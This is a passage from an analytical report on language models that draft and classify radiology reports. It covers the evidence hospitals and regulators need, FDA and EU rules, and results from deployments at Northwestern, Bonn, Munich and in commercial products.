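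Speed is a bigger problem for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's online service started answering in less than a second and then produced 25 to 30 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate it produces 200 to 240 tokens in eight seconds, and a reasoning model can easily use more than that before it reaches its answer. The 53-second reading time did not include this wait. Software that drafts from images can run before the radiologist opens the case, but software that drafts an Impression from the Findings can't start until the radiologist has dictated them. The Kyoto hospital chose a small model partly to keep response times short in routine use.

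The draft should also match the style of the radiologist who will sign it. Sorin and colleagues note that drafts tend to become generic, and every phrase a radiologist rewrites for style adds to the correction time. Reviewers in the impression-editing study changed nearly six words even in a specialist colleague's text, so a draft in the radiologist's own style might need less editing than a colleague's. Radiologists have also preferred customised Impressions in blinded comparisons. Rad AI says its customised drafts save about an hour in a nine-hour shift, according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Reader studies of this size cannot establish whether the drafts save that much time in routine care.

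If a draft matches the radiologist's style exactly, a missing finding may be harder to notice because no clumsy phrase makes the reader stop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, raises the concern that fluent, confident text may worsen automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

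## What evidence a hospital or regulator needs

Most of the results so far come from old reports, or from clinicians working on selected cases outside routine care. The sixth premise, that such evidence is enough for a hospital or regulator to rely on, is usually false for drafting Impressions and inferring categories. Few researchers have tested these systems in routine care, and most studies are too small to rule out rare but serious errors. US regulators nevertheless let vendors sell some text-only tools without review, which leaves hospitals to collect the missing evidence themselves.

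### The steps of evidence

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model processes old reports with known answers | Whether it can do the task at all | Other hospitals, and the effect on users |
| External validation | The model processes another institution's reports | Whether it copes with unfamiliar wording and cases | How it handles reports that researchers would exclude |
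| Reader study | Clinicians use its output on selected cases | Time, accuracy and automation bias | Behaviour under a normal workload |
| Silent running | The model processes live reports, but no clinician sees the output | Failures on unselected reports, and waiting times | Whether clinicians would catch its errors |
| Prospective use | Radiologists use the output in routine care | The effect on signed reports and on patients | Very rare errors, and later changes |
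| Monitoring | The hospital keeps checking samples | Decline after an update or a change in reporting | Whether patients would have done better without the tool |

Running a model silently, with its output hidden from radiologists, is cheap and safe for how much it can reveal. Researchers who test a model on old reports often remove the difficult ones. Rong and colleagues, for example, excluded incomplete descriptions of the coronary arteries. A model that runs silently processes every report, including half-finished dictations, corrections to earlier reports and texts that describe two examinations. The radiologist also writes the real Impression without seeing the model's, so automation bias doesn't affect the comparison.

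A prospective trial of a tool needs a comparison group. If a hospital compares the month before it introduced the tool with the month after, a new trainee or a quiet week in the emergency department could account for any difference. Randomly choosing which days or which radiologists get the tool mostly avoids this problem. The hospital should also assess the signed report rather than the draft, since the signed report affects the patient.

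To monitor a model, a hospital can easily count how many words radiologists change in each draft, but a falling count could mean either that the drafts have improved or that the radiologists have stopped reading them carefully. To tell which, someone else has to independently check a random sample of signed reports.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a serious error

Suppose a hospital checks n reports and finds no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system with a low rate will often get through a small test by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

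(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no serious errors in 100 reports, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. After 500 reports without one, the rate could be as high as 0.6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reports without a serious error. The impression-editing study from San Francisco had 40 generated Impressions, so even if none had contained a serious error, the true rate could have been as high as about 7%.

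One error raises the number of reports needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. A good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,000, it has only a 37% chance of processing 3,000 reports without an error. A hospital should therefore plan for a larger sample and decide beforehand how many errors it will accept.

The 3,000 must be separate cases. If three radiologists each rate the same 1,000 reports, the hospital has only 1,000 cases. The calculation also assumes that the checkers find every serious error. If they find only half, finding none in 3,000 cases shows that the rate is below 1 in 500.

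Some errors can occur only in certain reports, so only those reports count towards the number needed to test for them. Showing that a classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100 suspicious reports takes 300 suspicious reports without a miss. A screening service where 2% of reports are suspicious would have to process about 15,000 consecutive reports to collect that many. This is another reason to add extra suspicious reports to a test set.

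A limit of 1 in 1,000 is only an example. If radiologists make the same serious error in 1% of reports, it would be unreasonable to require a tool to be ten times safer before anyone may use it. About 300 reports without that error would show that the tool's error rate is below 1%.

### The review of 101 studies

Huang and colleagues searched for studies of generated medical reports published up to 15 May 2026 and found 101. Of these, 68 were retrospective or technical validations, 28 were non-randomised comparisons or reader studies, and five were prospective or were done in real clinical work. The team judged none to be at low risk of bias, rating 15 as moderate, 72 as high and 14 as serious.

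The most striking weakness is in how studies handle failed outputs, such as a blank answer or a report that stops halfway. Huang and colleagues rated 66 of the 68 technical validations at high risk of bias on this point, and the other two at serious risk. Suppose a model returns a usable Impression for 900 of 1,000 reports, and 855 of those are acceptable. A researcher who leaves out the 100 failures will report 95%, but a hospital that installs the model will get an acceptable Impression for 85.5% of its reports. Some of the 66 studies may have had no failures and not said so, which each paper could fix with one sentence.

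The team could not combine results across studies because no two studies of the same outcome defined it compatibly, tested a similar task and reported usable numbers. For example, one study might time how long radiologists take to read a case, and another how long they take to edit a draft.

Huang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all four outcomes they rated: expert acceptance, blinded preference, safety and workload. This means that the studies give little idea of the true effect, which could be better or worse than the published figures. Some of those figures are quite favourable. In the largest comparison, readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They found false positives in 11.3% of the AI reports and 9.7% of the radiologists', and false negatives in 18.5% and 17.8% respectively.

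(The review's main text misprints one of these counts. It gives the AI reports' false positives as 1,527 of 8,580, but the correct number, which appears in its summary table, is 971. The 1,527 are the false negatives in the radiologists' reports. The 8,580 are also repeated ratings by several readers, so they are not 8,580 separate cases.)

The lack of any low-risk study is slightly less worrying than it sounds. The review judged comparisons and reader studies by criteria under which "low" means roughly as trustworthy as a good randomised trial, a standard that non-randomised studies rarely meet. It judged technical validations by its own checklist, which nobody has formally validated. It also excluded preprints, so it probably under-represents the newest models. Only 11 of the 101 studies were about writing an Impression from existing text, while 61 were about writing reports from images.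 The review is therefore good evidence that researchers have not shown these systems to be safe, but weak evidence of how safely a current model summarises Findings.

### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. What matters is mainly the purpose for which a company sells its product, so a general chatbot does not become a device because a doctor asks it about a mammogram. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, takes software that supports clinical decisions out of the device rules if it meets four criteria. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January:

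1. The software does not process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient. The FDA's examples include a radiology report that mentions a BI-RADS category 4 lesion.
3. It offers a health professional recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

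A drafted Impression usually proposes one conclusion, and the FDA normally considers a specific diagnosis to be more than a recommendation. Since January 2026, however, it has applied enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is almost identical to drafting an Impression. In it, software turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary for the report, with a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the summary.

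This reversed the FDA's earlier position. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the FDA would have regulated such a tool under the 2022 version, even though it works from text. He thought the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases". Enforcement discretion is a policy rather than a right, so the FDA could reverse the change.

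| Software | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Drafts a summary from the radiologist's findings, for a professional to finalise | Enforcement discretion, if it meets the other criteria |
| Does the same but also analyses the image | Device |
| Uses a radiologist's score of a head CT to say whether to start a stroke drug | Device |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without explaining how it chose them | Device |
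| Gives recommendations to patients or their carers | Device |

The FDA's mammogram example is the most relevant to category inference. It describes hypothetical software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography findings, and lists options for the doctor. Although the decision isn't urgent, the software is still a device because the doctor can't see which facts it used, which of them influenced the result, or how representative the training cases were.

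The FDA does not discuss a tool that infers a BI-RADS category from the Findings. Such a tool would resemble the drafting example if it showed which finding and which rule led to category 4, but would look more like the mammogram example if it returned only "4". Diagnostic recommendations must also come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, a condition that Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also emphasises. A vendor can hardly list everything that shaped a general LLM's answer, but it would probably have a stronger case if the prompt supplied the current BI-RADS rules and the software cited them.

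Software that only corrects grammar or moves a radiologist's sentences into a template raises fewer questions, because it makes no recommendation and so is presumably not a medical device. Plain-language summaries for patients are riskier. A model may add its own follow-up advice, as happened in tests by Paschali and colleagues, and the FDA treats software that gives patients recommendations as a medical device.

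### The rules in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, how software is regulated also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Software intended for diagnosis is a device whether it analyses images or text. If it supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, a notified body, which is an independent organisation, must generally assess it before the company can sell it. A tool that proposes a diagnosis or a BI-RADS category from the Findings would therefore probably need this assessment, while one that only tidies the wording probably would not. The regulation has no exception like the FDA's for summaries that a professional will finalise.

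The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. These duties are not yet in force. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's summary of the new timetable lists a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

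The AI Act's requirements may never apply to medical devices in their present form. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules, and the European Parliament's public health committee kept most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. A company planning a European product has to prepare for more than one outcome.

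### What a breakthrough designation means

In 2026 two companies announced that the FDA had given their report-drafting software a Breakthrough Device Designation. The designation does not allow either company to sell the software for clinical use in the United States.

Aidoc received its FDA breakthrough device designation in June. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes the company's product, First Read, as software that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. Harrison.ai received its designation in November, for software that also uses earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history. Both products analyse images, so the exception for text-only summaries does not cover them.

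According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, breakthrough designation gives a company more chances to discuss its plans with the agency and priority review of its submissions, but the device must still meet the normal standards of safety and effectiveness. The FDA decides whether to grant the designation before it has the evidence for authorisation, and asks only whether there is a "reasonable expectation" of more effective treatment or diagnosis, according to NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023). A company can support its request with published articles, preliminary studies or even design documents.

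By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and authorised 185 of the devices for sale, or about 15%. The rest did not necessarily fail, since many of the companies may still be collecting data or may not have applied.

*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) states that the company's software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared or approved it. The announcement also reports a pilot reader study in which the software's drafts cut reporting time by 49%, and an internal test in which the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Both results are promising, but the second shows only that the abnormalities were in the drafts. Radiologists may still have overlooked or deleted them, and the company gives no matching figure for false findings that the drafts introduced.

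As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any tool that drafts reports from images, though it has cleared related products. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software, built on a large general-purpose imaging model, that detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The FDA cleared it for detection, not for writing reports. The clearance was a 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is a useful check, but it does not establish that the device improves patients' outcomes.

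### Local validation, privacy and the signature

Regulatory clearance would not show that a tool works at a particular hospital, and a text tool may not have clearance at all. Huang and colleagues recommend testing the tool on the exact task the hospital will use it for, with the hospital's own templates, patients, review process and computer systems. Local testing matters because performance can vary between hospitals, as in the breast ultrasound study by Cheng and colleagues, where the same models did far worse at one hospital than at two others.

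In a sensible local test, the hospital would fix the model version and prompt, use consecutive reports instead of chosen ones, count every failed output as an error, and set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Checking the outputs would take the most time: 100 hours for 3,000 reports, at two minutes each. Hospitals that use the same version could share the search for rare errors, although each would still need a smaller test of its own.

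When a vendor updates the model, the hospital has to repeat part of this work. A hospital that rechecks 100 signed reports a month needs two and a half years to reach 3,000, and the vendor may well replace the model before then. For regulated devices, the FDA partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer gets advance approval for specified kinds of change and for how it will test them. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, argue that under this approach a company has to manage unsupported statements for as long as the product is in use. A text tool under enforcement discretion needs no such plan, so the hospital should ask for a contract term that requires notice of updates.

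Privacy limits how a hospital can test and run these tools. Radiology reports are health data, and sending them to a vendor's computers generally requires a contract that restricts what the vendor may do with them. Deleting the patient's name may not make a report anonymous, because the free text can contain dates, a doctor's name or a rare disease that identifies the patient. A hospital can avoid sending reports out by running an open model on its own computers. But it must still protect the drafts and corrections it stores for monitoring, which are also health data.

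The FDA's exception covers only drafts that a professional will review and finalise, so it depends on the signing radiologist being responsible for the whole report. If a patient is harmed, the vendor may also be liable, depending on the country and on whether the software was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product. To work out what went wrong, the hospital needs to keep the original draft, the signed text and the model version. If it keeps only the signed text, nobody can tell whether the model left out a tumour or the radiologist deleted it.

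Hospital managers share the responsibility in practice, whatever the law says. If they double each radiologist's list after reading that drafts halve reporting time, they remove the checking time that the drafts' safety depends on. It would be better to measure how long a careful check takes before setting the workload.

### Whether the bar is too high or too low

Harrison.ai thinks US rules are too strict, and in October 2025 it asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from the 510(k) process under certain conditions. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes its complaint that current policies are "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". Delay does have drawbacks, and Harrison.ai cites research from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute which found that waiting times for the results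 of Medicare outpatient scans roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. In Europe, a panel covered in RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* also asked for simpler rules.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, and its reasons are fairly convincing. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked at every device it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put all of those applications on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance testing or results, and many came from companies with earlier clearances. The holds suggest that even experienced companies submit inadequate tests, though they don't prove that any device was dangerous. The FDA still cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) process in 2025.

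The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice if a device got worse. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This problem applies less to a drafted Impression, which the radiologist can compare with the Findings, but it applies fully to a category that determines whether a woman has a biopsy.

The petition was about software for images, so its refusal doesn't settle what to require of low-risk text tools. The complaint about excessive demands is stronger for these tools. A program that copies stated BI-RADS categories into a research registry cannot cause a biopsy to be cancelled, so checking a few hundred reports, then occasional samples, should be enough. Requiring a prospective trial would delay the research without protecting anyone. Researchers who conclude that "LLMs are not ready for clinical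 use" should specify which use they mean.

The US bar for text tools that influence care looks too low. The FDA regulates software largely according to whether it analyses an image, but a woman whose BI-RADS category 4 becomes a 2 misses the same biopsy whether the software misread her mammogram or her report. A radiologist who has just dictated the Findings is well placed to spot a bad summary, which is the best defence of the FDA's distinction, but the fourth criterion requires only that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, not that they do. Lotter mentions the risk that a professional will fail to catch a wrong recommendation. The FDA recognises automation bias but is concerned about it mainly in urgent decisions, while the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong BI-RADS suggestions on mammograms, which are seldom urgent.

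In Europe, the TÜV-Verband warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent checks, and Harrison.ai would save money from an exemption, so neither is a neutral judge of how strict the requirements should be.

Regulators have options between a full review and none. The American College of Radiology responded to Harrison.ai's request with conditions for any exemption, which AuntMinnie lists in *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. They include qualified users, more transparency before and after a product reaches the market, and a way for the FDA to see which exempt devices companies are selling. Similar conditions would suit Impression-drafting tools well and would cost far less than premarket review. At present, vendors of these tools can have much the same freedom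 that Harrison.ai asked for, with a radiologist's final check as the main safeguard.

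## What happened where such systems were used

Hospitals use language models to draft, check and sort radiology reports, and some results contradict the claim that they are unusable. In the best study from routine care, radiologists finished X-ray reports 15.5% faster when they started from a model's draft, and reviewers found no loss of quality. The evidence is weaker for using models to write the Impression from the Findings. This was one of the least successful tasks in a pilot at a German hospital, although US companies already sell software for it.

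### Four ways to fail

A hospital may never deploy a system. If it does, staff may hardly use it, use it without benefit, or harm patients by using it. Evidence that one of these failures happened doesn't show that the others did.

Systems that never reach patients are the easiest to identify because their developers often publish test results. Mall and colleagues state that neither of Harrison.ai's two drafting models is cleared for clinical use in any country. In a 2025 evaluation run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, 113 participants assessed reports on 117 cases. They found drafts by the older model, Harrison.Rad 1, clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. The model did clearly worse, but the radiologists' reports would also have fallen short of a 95% acceptance requirement.

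Tools that nobody uses are less likely to be documented. A hospital has little reason to write a paper about a pilot that petered out, and the vendor can count the hospital as a customer once it signs the contract. Published deployments therefore probably look better than typical ones. But a lack of publications isn't evidence of failure, since a hospital that uses a model for an internal audit has no particular reason to publish either.

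Harm is even harder to count. If drafting software caused one seriously harmful error in every 100,000 signed reports, ten million reports would contain 100 such errors. An error reaches an incident database only if someone notices it, realises that it came from the draft and not from the radiologist who signed it, and reports it. If that happened one time in 20, the database would receive five incident reports. An empty database could mean that the software is safe, that nobody traced its errors, or that nobody used it. Five incident reports would be just as hard to interpret without knowing how many drafts the software had written and how often radiologists make the same error unaided.

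### Drafted X-ray reports at Northwestern

The strongest evidence in favour of drafting comes from Northwestern, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe what they believe was the first prospective test of a generative model for interpreting images in live radiology practice. (A different team reviewed the 101 studies of generated reports.) Northwestern's staff built the model themselves and ran the study from November 2023 to April 2024.

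The model wrote a full report from the X-ray, an earlier X-ray for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. This is harder than summarising the Findings section. The model ran as soon as the images were complete and took a median of three seconds, so radiologists seldom had to wait. In their usual dictation software, they could pick a template that already contained the draft, then edit it.

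The team compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used one. The average time fell by 29.4 seconds, from 189.2 to 159.8. The margin of error is 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be about 8 to 51 seconds. Over all the drafted reports, the average saving adds up to about 98 hours. The paper gives the total as just over 63 hours, but its estimate that drafts cut the work from 79 shifts to 67 fits 98 hours better.

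Similar radiologists who didn't use the model showed no detectable change in their times, so a quiet winter can't explain the result. The saving also remained whichever radiologist the team left out. But the trial was not randomised: radiologists chose when to use a draft, and the team matched cases by radiologist and by whether they showed the chest, not by difficulty. If radiologists tended to use drafts for easy cases, some of the 29-second saving came from the cases being easier.

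The study found no clear decline in quality on either of its measures. Other radiologists rated 800 reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or wording. Radiologists later added corrections to 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of the drafted ones. These results make a large decline in quality unlikely, but rare errors could still have become modestly more common. The correction counts are compatible with a rate from about half to about twice the earlier one, and they include only errors that somebody noticed.

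Radiologists' edits amounted to 31% of the words in the draft for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays, but the team found no evidence that drafts saved less time on the other X-rays. The number of words a radiologist changes may therefore be a poor measure of how useful a draft is, which is another reason to be cautious about the word counts from the San Francisco study of edited Impressions.

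Huang and colleagues also built an alert for unexpected cases of pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. A program classified the machine-written draft reports by searching their text for such cases. It ran silently on 97,651 X-rays and raised 78 alerts, about one a day. The radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of these. Radiologists had contacted the clinical team about 33 cases that met the criteria, and the program flagged 24 of them. Alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, whereas radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the team.

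One emergency patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but no clinician saw the alerts, so the study could not test whether clinicians would have acted on them.

This study is good evidence against the view that generated reports are unusable. The part of the model that wrote the text had only 125 million parameters, which was tiny even in 2023, so current models could well do better. The study is weaker evidence of how willingly radiologists would adopt such a tool. Half of the 12 radiologists in the chest comparison used between 49 and 938 drafts each, but the hospital introduced the tool in stages, so those who used few drafts might only have started late.

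### A one-week pilot in Bonn

Results varied greatly by task when University Hospital Bonn piloted an LLM on text. Nowak, Laß and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on a hospital server with no outside connection (*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, 2026). For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, could use ten ready-made prompts whenever they found them helpful.

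Afterwards, the radiologists scored each task out of 10. Median quality was 9.5 for translating reports, 8.5 for both correcting language and making recommendations based on radiology guidelines, and 6.0 for writing a conclusion from the findings. The drafted conclusions were also hard to edit, with a median of 5.0 for ease of editing, compared with 10.0 for translations.

The radiologists also reported critical errors, meaning omissions, unsupported statements or other mistakes that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. They reported these errors in the four tasks listed in the table and none in the other six, which included translation, language correction and simplifying reports.

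| Task | Radiologists who used it | Saw one critical error | Saw several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a conclusion | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Correcting or improving a report's content | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding diagnoses | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Structuring a CT report | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that a model is safer when it reworks an existing text than when it has to produce new content. The quality scores support this, but the error counts barely do. Three of 16 radiologists reporting errors is not meaningfully worse than two of 18, and correcting a report also reworks a text. The counts also depend on how often each person used a prompt, since someone who generated 30 conclusions had more chances to see an error than someone who generated two. Radiologists could report only the errors they noticed, a serious limit when the main worry is that people overlook omissions.

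For diagnosis coding, the model suggested codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Radiologists who used it scored the task's potential at 9.0 out of 10, but said that checking the codes left little gain over looking them up by hand. Their comments illustrate the break-even condition, but are hard to reconcile with their median estimate of the time saved, which was 3.5, apparently in minutes, and would be a large saving. Checking can also offset the time saved by image software. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones.

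Activity during the system's pilot peaked on the first day. The system is now a permanent service open to more than 10,000 hospital employees, who must complete a course before they can log in. Its permanent status shows that the hospital thought it worth keeping, but not how many people use it or for what. The staff council agreed to it on condition that use stayed voluntary and that the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor employees. The limit on statistics is a reasonable protection for staff, but it makes it harder to find out whether a tool has fallen out of use.

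### Reading reports in bulk

The largest-scale use has been extracting information from existing reports. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) processed 2.19 million reports that a Munich university hospital had accumulated between 2010 and 2025. The EU-funded project used gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For each report, the model chose one or more of 150 templates and copied the content into the fields. It ran for about 1,680 hours (ten weeks) on a single graphics processor and produced an output for 96.5% of the reports, but nobody checked the outputs individually.

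Choosing the template is a classification task, and it was the weak point. The model picked the best set of templates for 74.4% of 914 test reports. It did so for 83.0% of reports on one region of the body, but for only 29.7% of reports on several regions.

Five residents then corrected the output for 920 X-ray and CT reports, all of which had a suitable template. They found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). They left 88.7% of the fields unchanged, but because each report has many fields, they still edited an average of three per report. Only 7.6% of the X-ray reports and 25.6% of the CT reports needed no edits.

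Most of the serious errors were omissions. Among the 100 outputs that differed most from their corrected versions, incomplete copying was the main error in 63 and invented content in four. Puttkammer and colleagues consider omissions the easier problem, because a missing statement leaves a visibly empty field. That is true for someone who has the original report open, but a researcher searching the archive will see "not mentioned" whether the radiologist never mentioned a nodule or the model left it out.

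If the rates of unsupported content held across the archive, the output for roughly 20,000 of its X-ray and CT reports would contain some. A researcher looking for patients with a rare disease can tolerate this, because they can check the original report before relying on the output. The alternative is free text that nobody has time to read. The study was retrospective, so it did not test the output in patient care, but it is evidence against the general claim that LLMs cannot process radiology reports usefully.

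Hospitals used software to read radiology reports before LLMs became common. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes how Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, studied software that looks for blood clots in CT scans of the lung arteries. Over about 17 months from September 2021, radiologists entered "yes" or "no" for a clot in a template. A locally built language tool checked each entry against the report, and people reviewed the mismatches. The radiologist and the image software disagreed in 2% of cases, and the software was right in 23% of those.

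A similar check found diagnoses that radiologists had missed. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) covered more than 111,000 CT scans. A scan went to a person for review if the report was negative, the image software had found something, and nobody had looked at the software's output. Of the 46 scans that met these conditions, 26 contained the missed finding. The check took little work, with fewer than two scans reviewed for each missed finding, but it excluded cases in which the radiologist had viewed the software's result.

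### The First Read results

*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, December 2026) reported that radiologists made fewer important errors when they used First Read, Aidoc's software for drafting reports from images. The finding comes from an Aidoc announcement of a "preliminary" study of more than 20,000 cases. Independent specialists reviewed the reports without knowing which radiologists had used the software.

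| Reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

If the software caused the whole difference, it would prevent 20 such discrepancies in every 1,000 CT reports and 15 in every 1,000 chest X-ray reports. That would exceed any benefit measured at Northwestern, where quality stayed the same. It would also partly answer the concern about automation bias, because the gain would already take into account any errors radiologists made by trusting the drafts.

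The rates without First Read are high but plausible. *RADAR* (2026) puts discrepancies at about 3% to 5% of routine interpretations. It also cites large studies in which about 2.6% of emergency readings had a discrepancy serious enough to require notifying a physician directly. Aidoc's percentages cover only discrepancies likely to matter, so its unassisted radiologists may have done somewhat worse than usual, or its reviewers may have been strict.

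Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring the software, but it doesn't make the two groups of reports comparable. If the radiologists who used First Read were more experienced or had easier scans, they would have had fewer discrepancies anyway. The company's figures are promising, but they don't establish a benefit in routine care until a full account shows how cases ended up in each group. Aidoc (2026) says First Read is for investigational use only, and the company told MedTech Dive that it still had to finish trials before it could get clearance.

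### How far commercial tools have spread

Companies report wide adoption of reporting software that includes AI. Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026) reports Rad AI's projection that its products will cover more than 80 million examinations a year. This figure is not a count of drafted Impressions, because Rad AI also sells the reporting software around them and the projection includes organisations that have only recently chosen the company. Rad AI's statement that over a third of existing customers expanded their business with it in 2026 is more informative, since those customers had presumably tried the products first.

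LVHN, a Pennsylvania hospital network, announced that it was introducing software that writes the impression section of a report from the radiologist's dictation. Such an announcement shows that a hospital bought the tool, but not whether its radiologists keep the drafts or rewrite them.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies belongs to Radiology Partners, a large US practice group. In Imaging Technology News' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces AI-Native Reporting Platform Built for Radiology Workflows* (2026), Mosaic says that thousands of radiologists in affiliated practices already have its reporting system. Its chief medical AI officer, Nina Kottler, was interviewed by Hall (2026) in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. Based on eight million reports, Kottler put the efficiency gain from drafted reports at 20% for CT and about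 31% for X-rays.

With eight million reports, chance is an unlikely explanation, but bias is still possible. If radiologists used drafts mostly for simple cases, a larger sample would not correct the resulting bias. "Efficiency" is also ambiguous. If it means reports per hour, a gain of 20% shortens the time per report by 17%, and a gain of 31% shortens it by 24%. The X-ray figure is then larger than Northwestern's 15.5%, but not vastly larger. Together, the two results make it more likely that drafts from images save some time in practice.

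The companies behind these figures have financial ties to one another. Poff (2024) disclosed in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow* that Radiology Partners held a minority interest in Aidoc and an indirect one in Rad AI. If it still holds these interests, it has a financial interest in the success of First Read, Rad AI's products and Mosaic's products. The figures may still be accurate, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected companies would be.

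### Which uses took hold

| Use | Cost of an error | Work of checking | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring an archive for research | Usually low | Samples, or the original report when needed | Very large, since nobody would do it by hand |
| Comparing reports with image software | Low for a false alarm | A few mismatches | None, but it finds missed diagnoses |
| Translating or correcting a report | Moderate | Easy for someone who knows both languages or wrote the report | Not timed |
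| Drafting X-ray reports from images | High | Part of the radiologist's normal reading | About 29 seconds per report at Northwestern |
| Drafting Impressions from Findings | High | Comparison with the Findings | Uncertain |
| Coding diagnoses | Usually low | Nearly as much as finding the code | Apparently little |
| Inferring a BI-RADS category | High | As much as deciding the category | Almost none |

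The successful uses either saved more work than they created or did something no one had time to do before. The harm an error could cause doesn't explain very well which uses succeeded. Coding was a disappointment in Bonn, although a wrong diagnosis code seldom injures anyone. A wrong X-ray report can be dangerous, but drafting worked at Northwestern, where radiologists had to look at the images anyway and could check the draft as they did so. Hospitals may be avoiding the most dangerous uses, so the harm from errors could matter more than these few cases suggest.

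Drafting Impressions is the most widespread commercial use of these systems on text, but it did poorly in Bonn, where a different kind of product was used. Bonn's radiologists used a general model with a standard prompt, while Rad AI trains its model on each radiologist's old reports. In the Moffitt Cancer Center comparison, independent radiologists rated Impressions drafted this way as highly as human ones. Bonn's result is therefore poor evidence against customised drafting, although strong sales are not good evidence that it is safe.

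None of these deployments used a model to infer a patient's BI-RADS category. The favourable results show that language models are usable for some radiology tasks, but they do not justify letting one decide whether a woman needs a biopsy.
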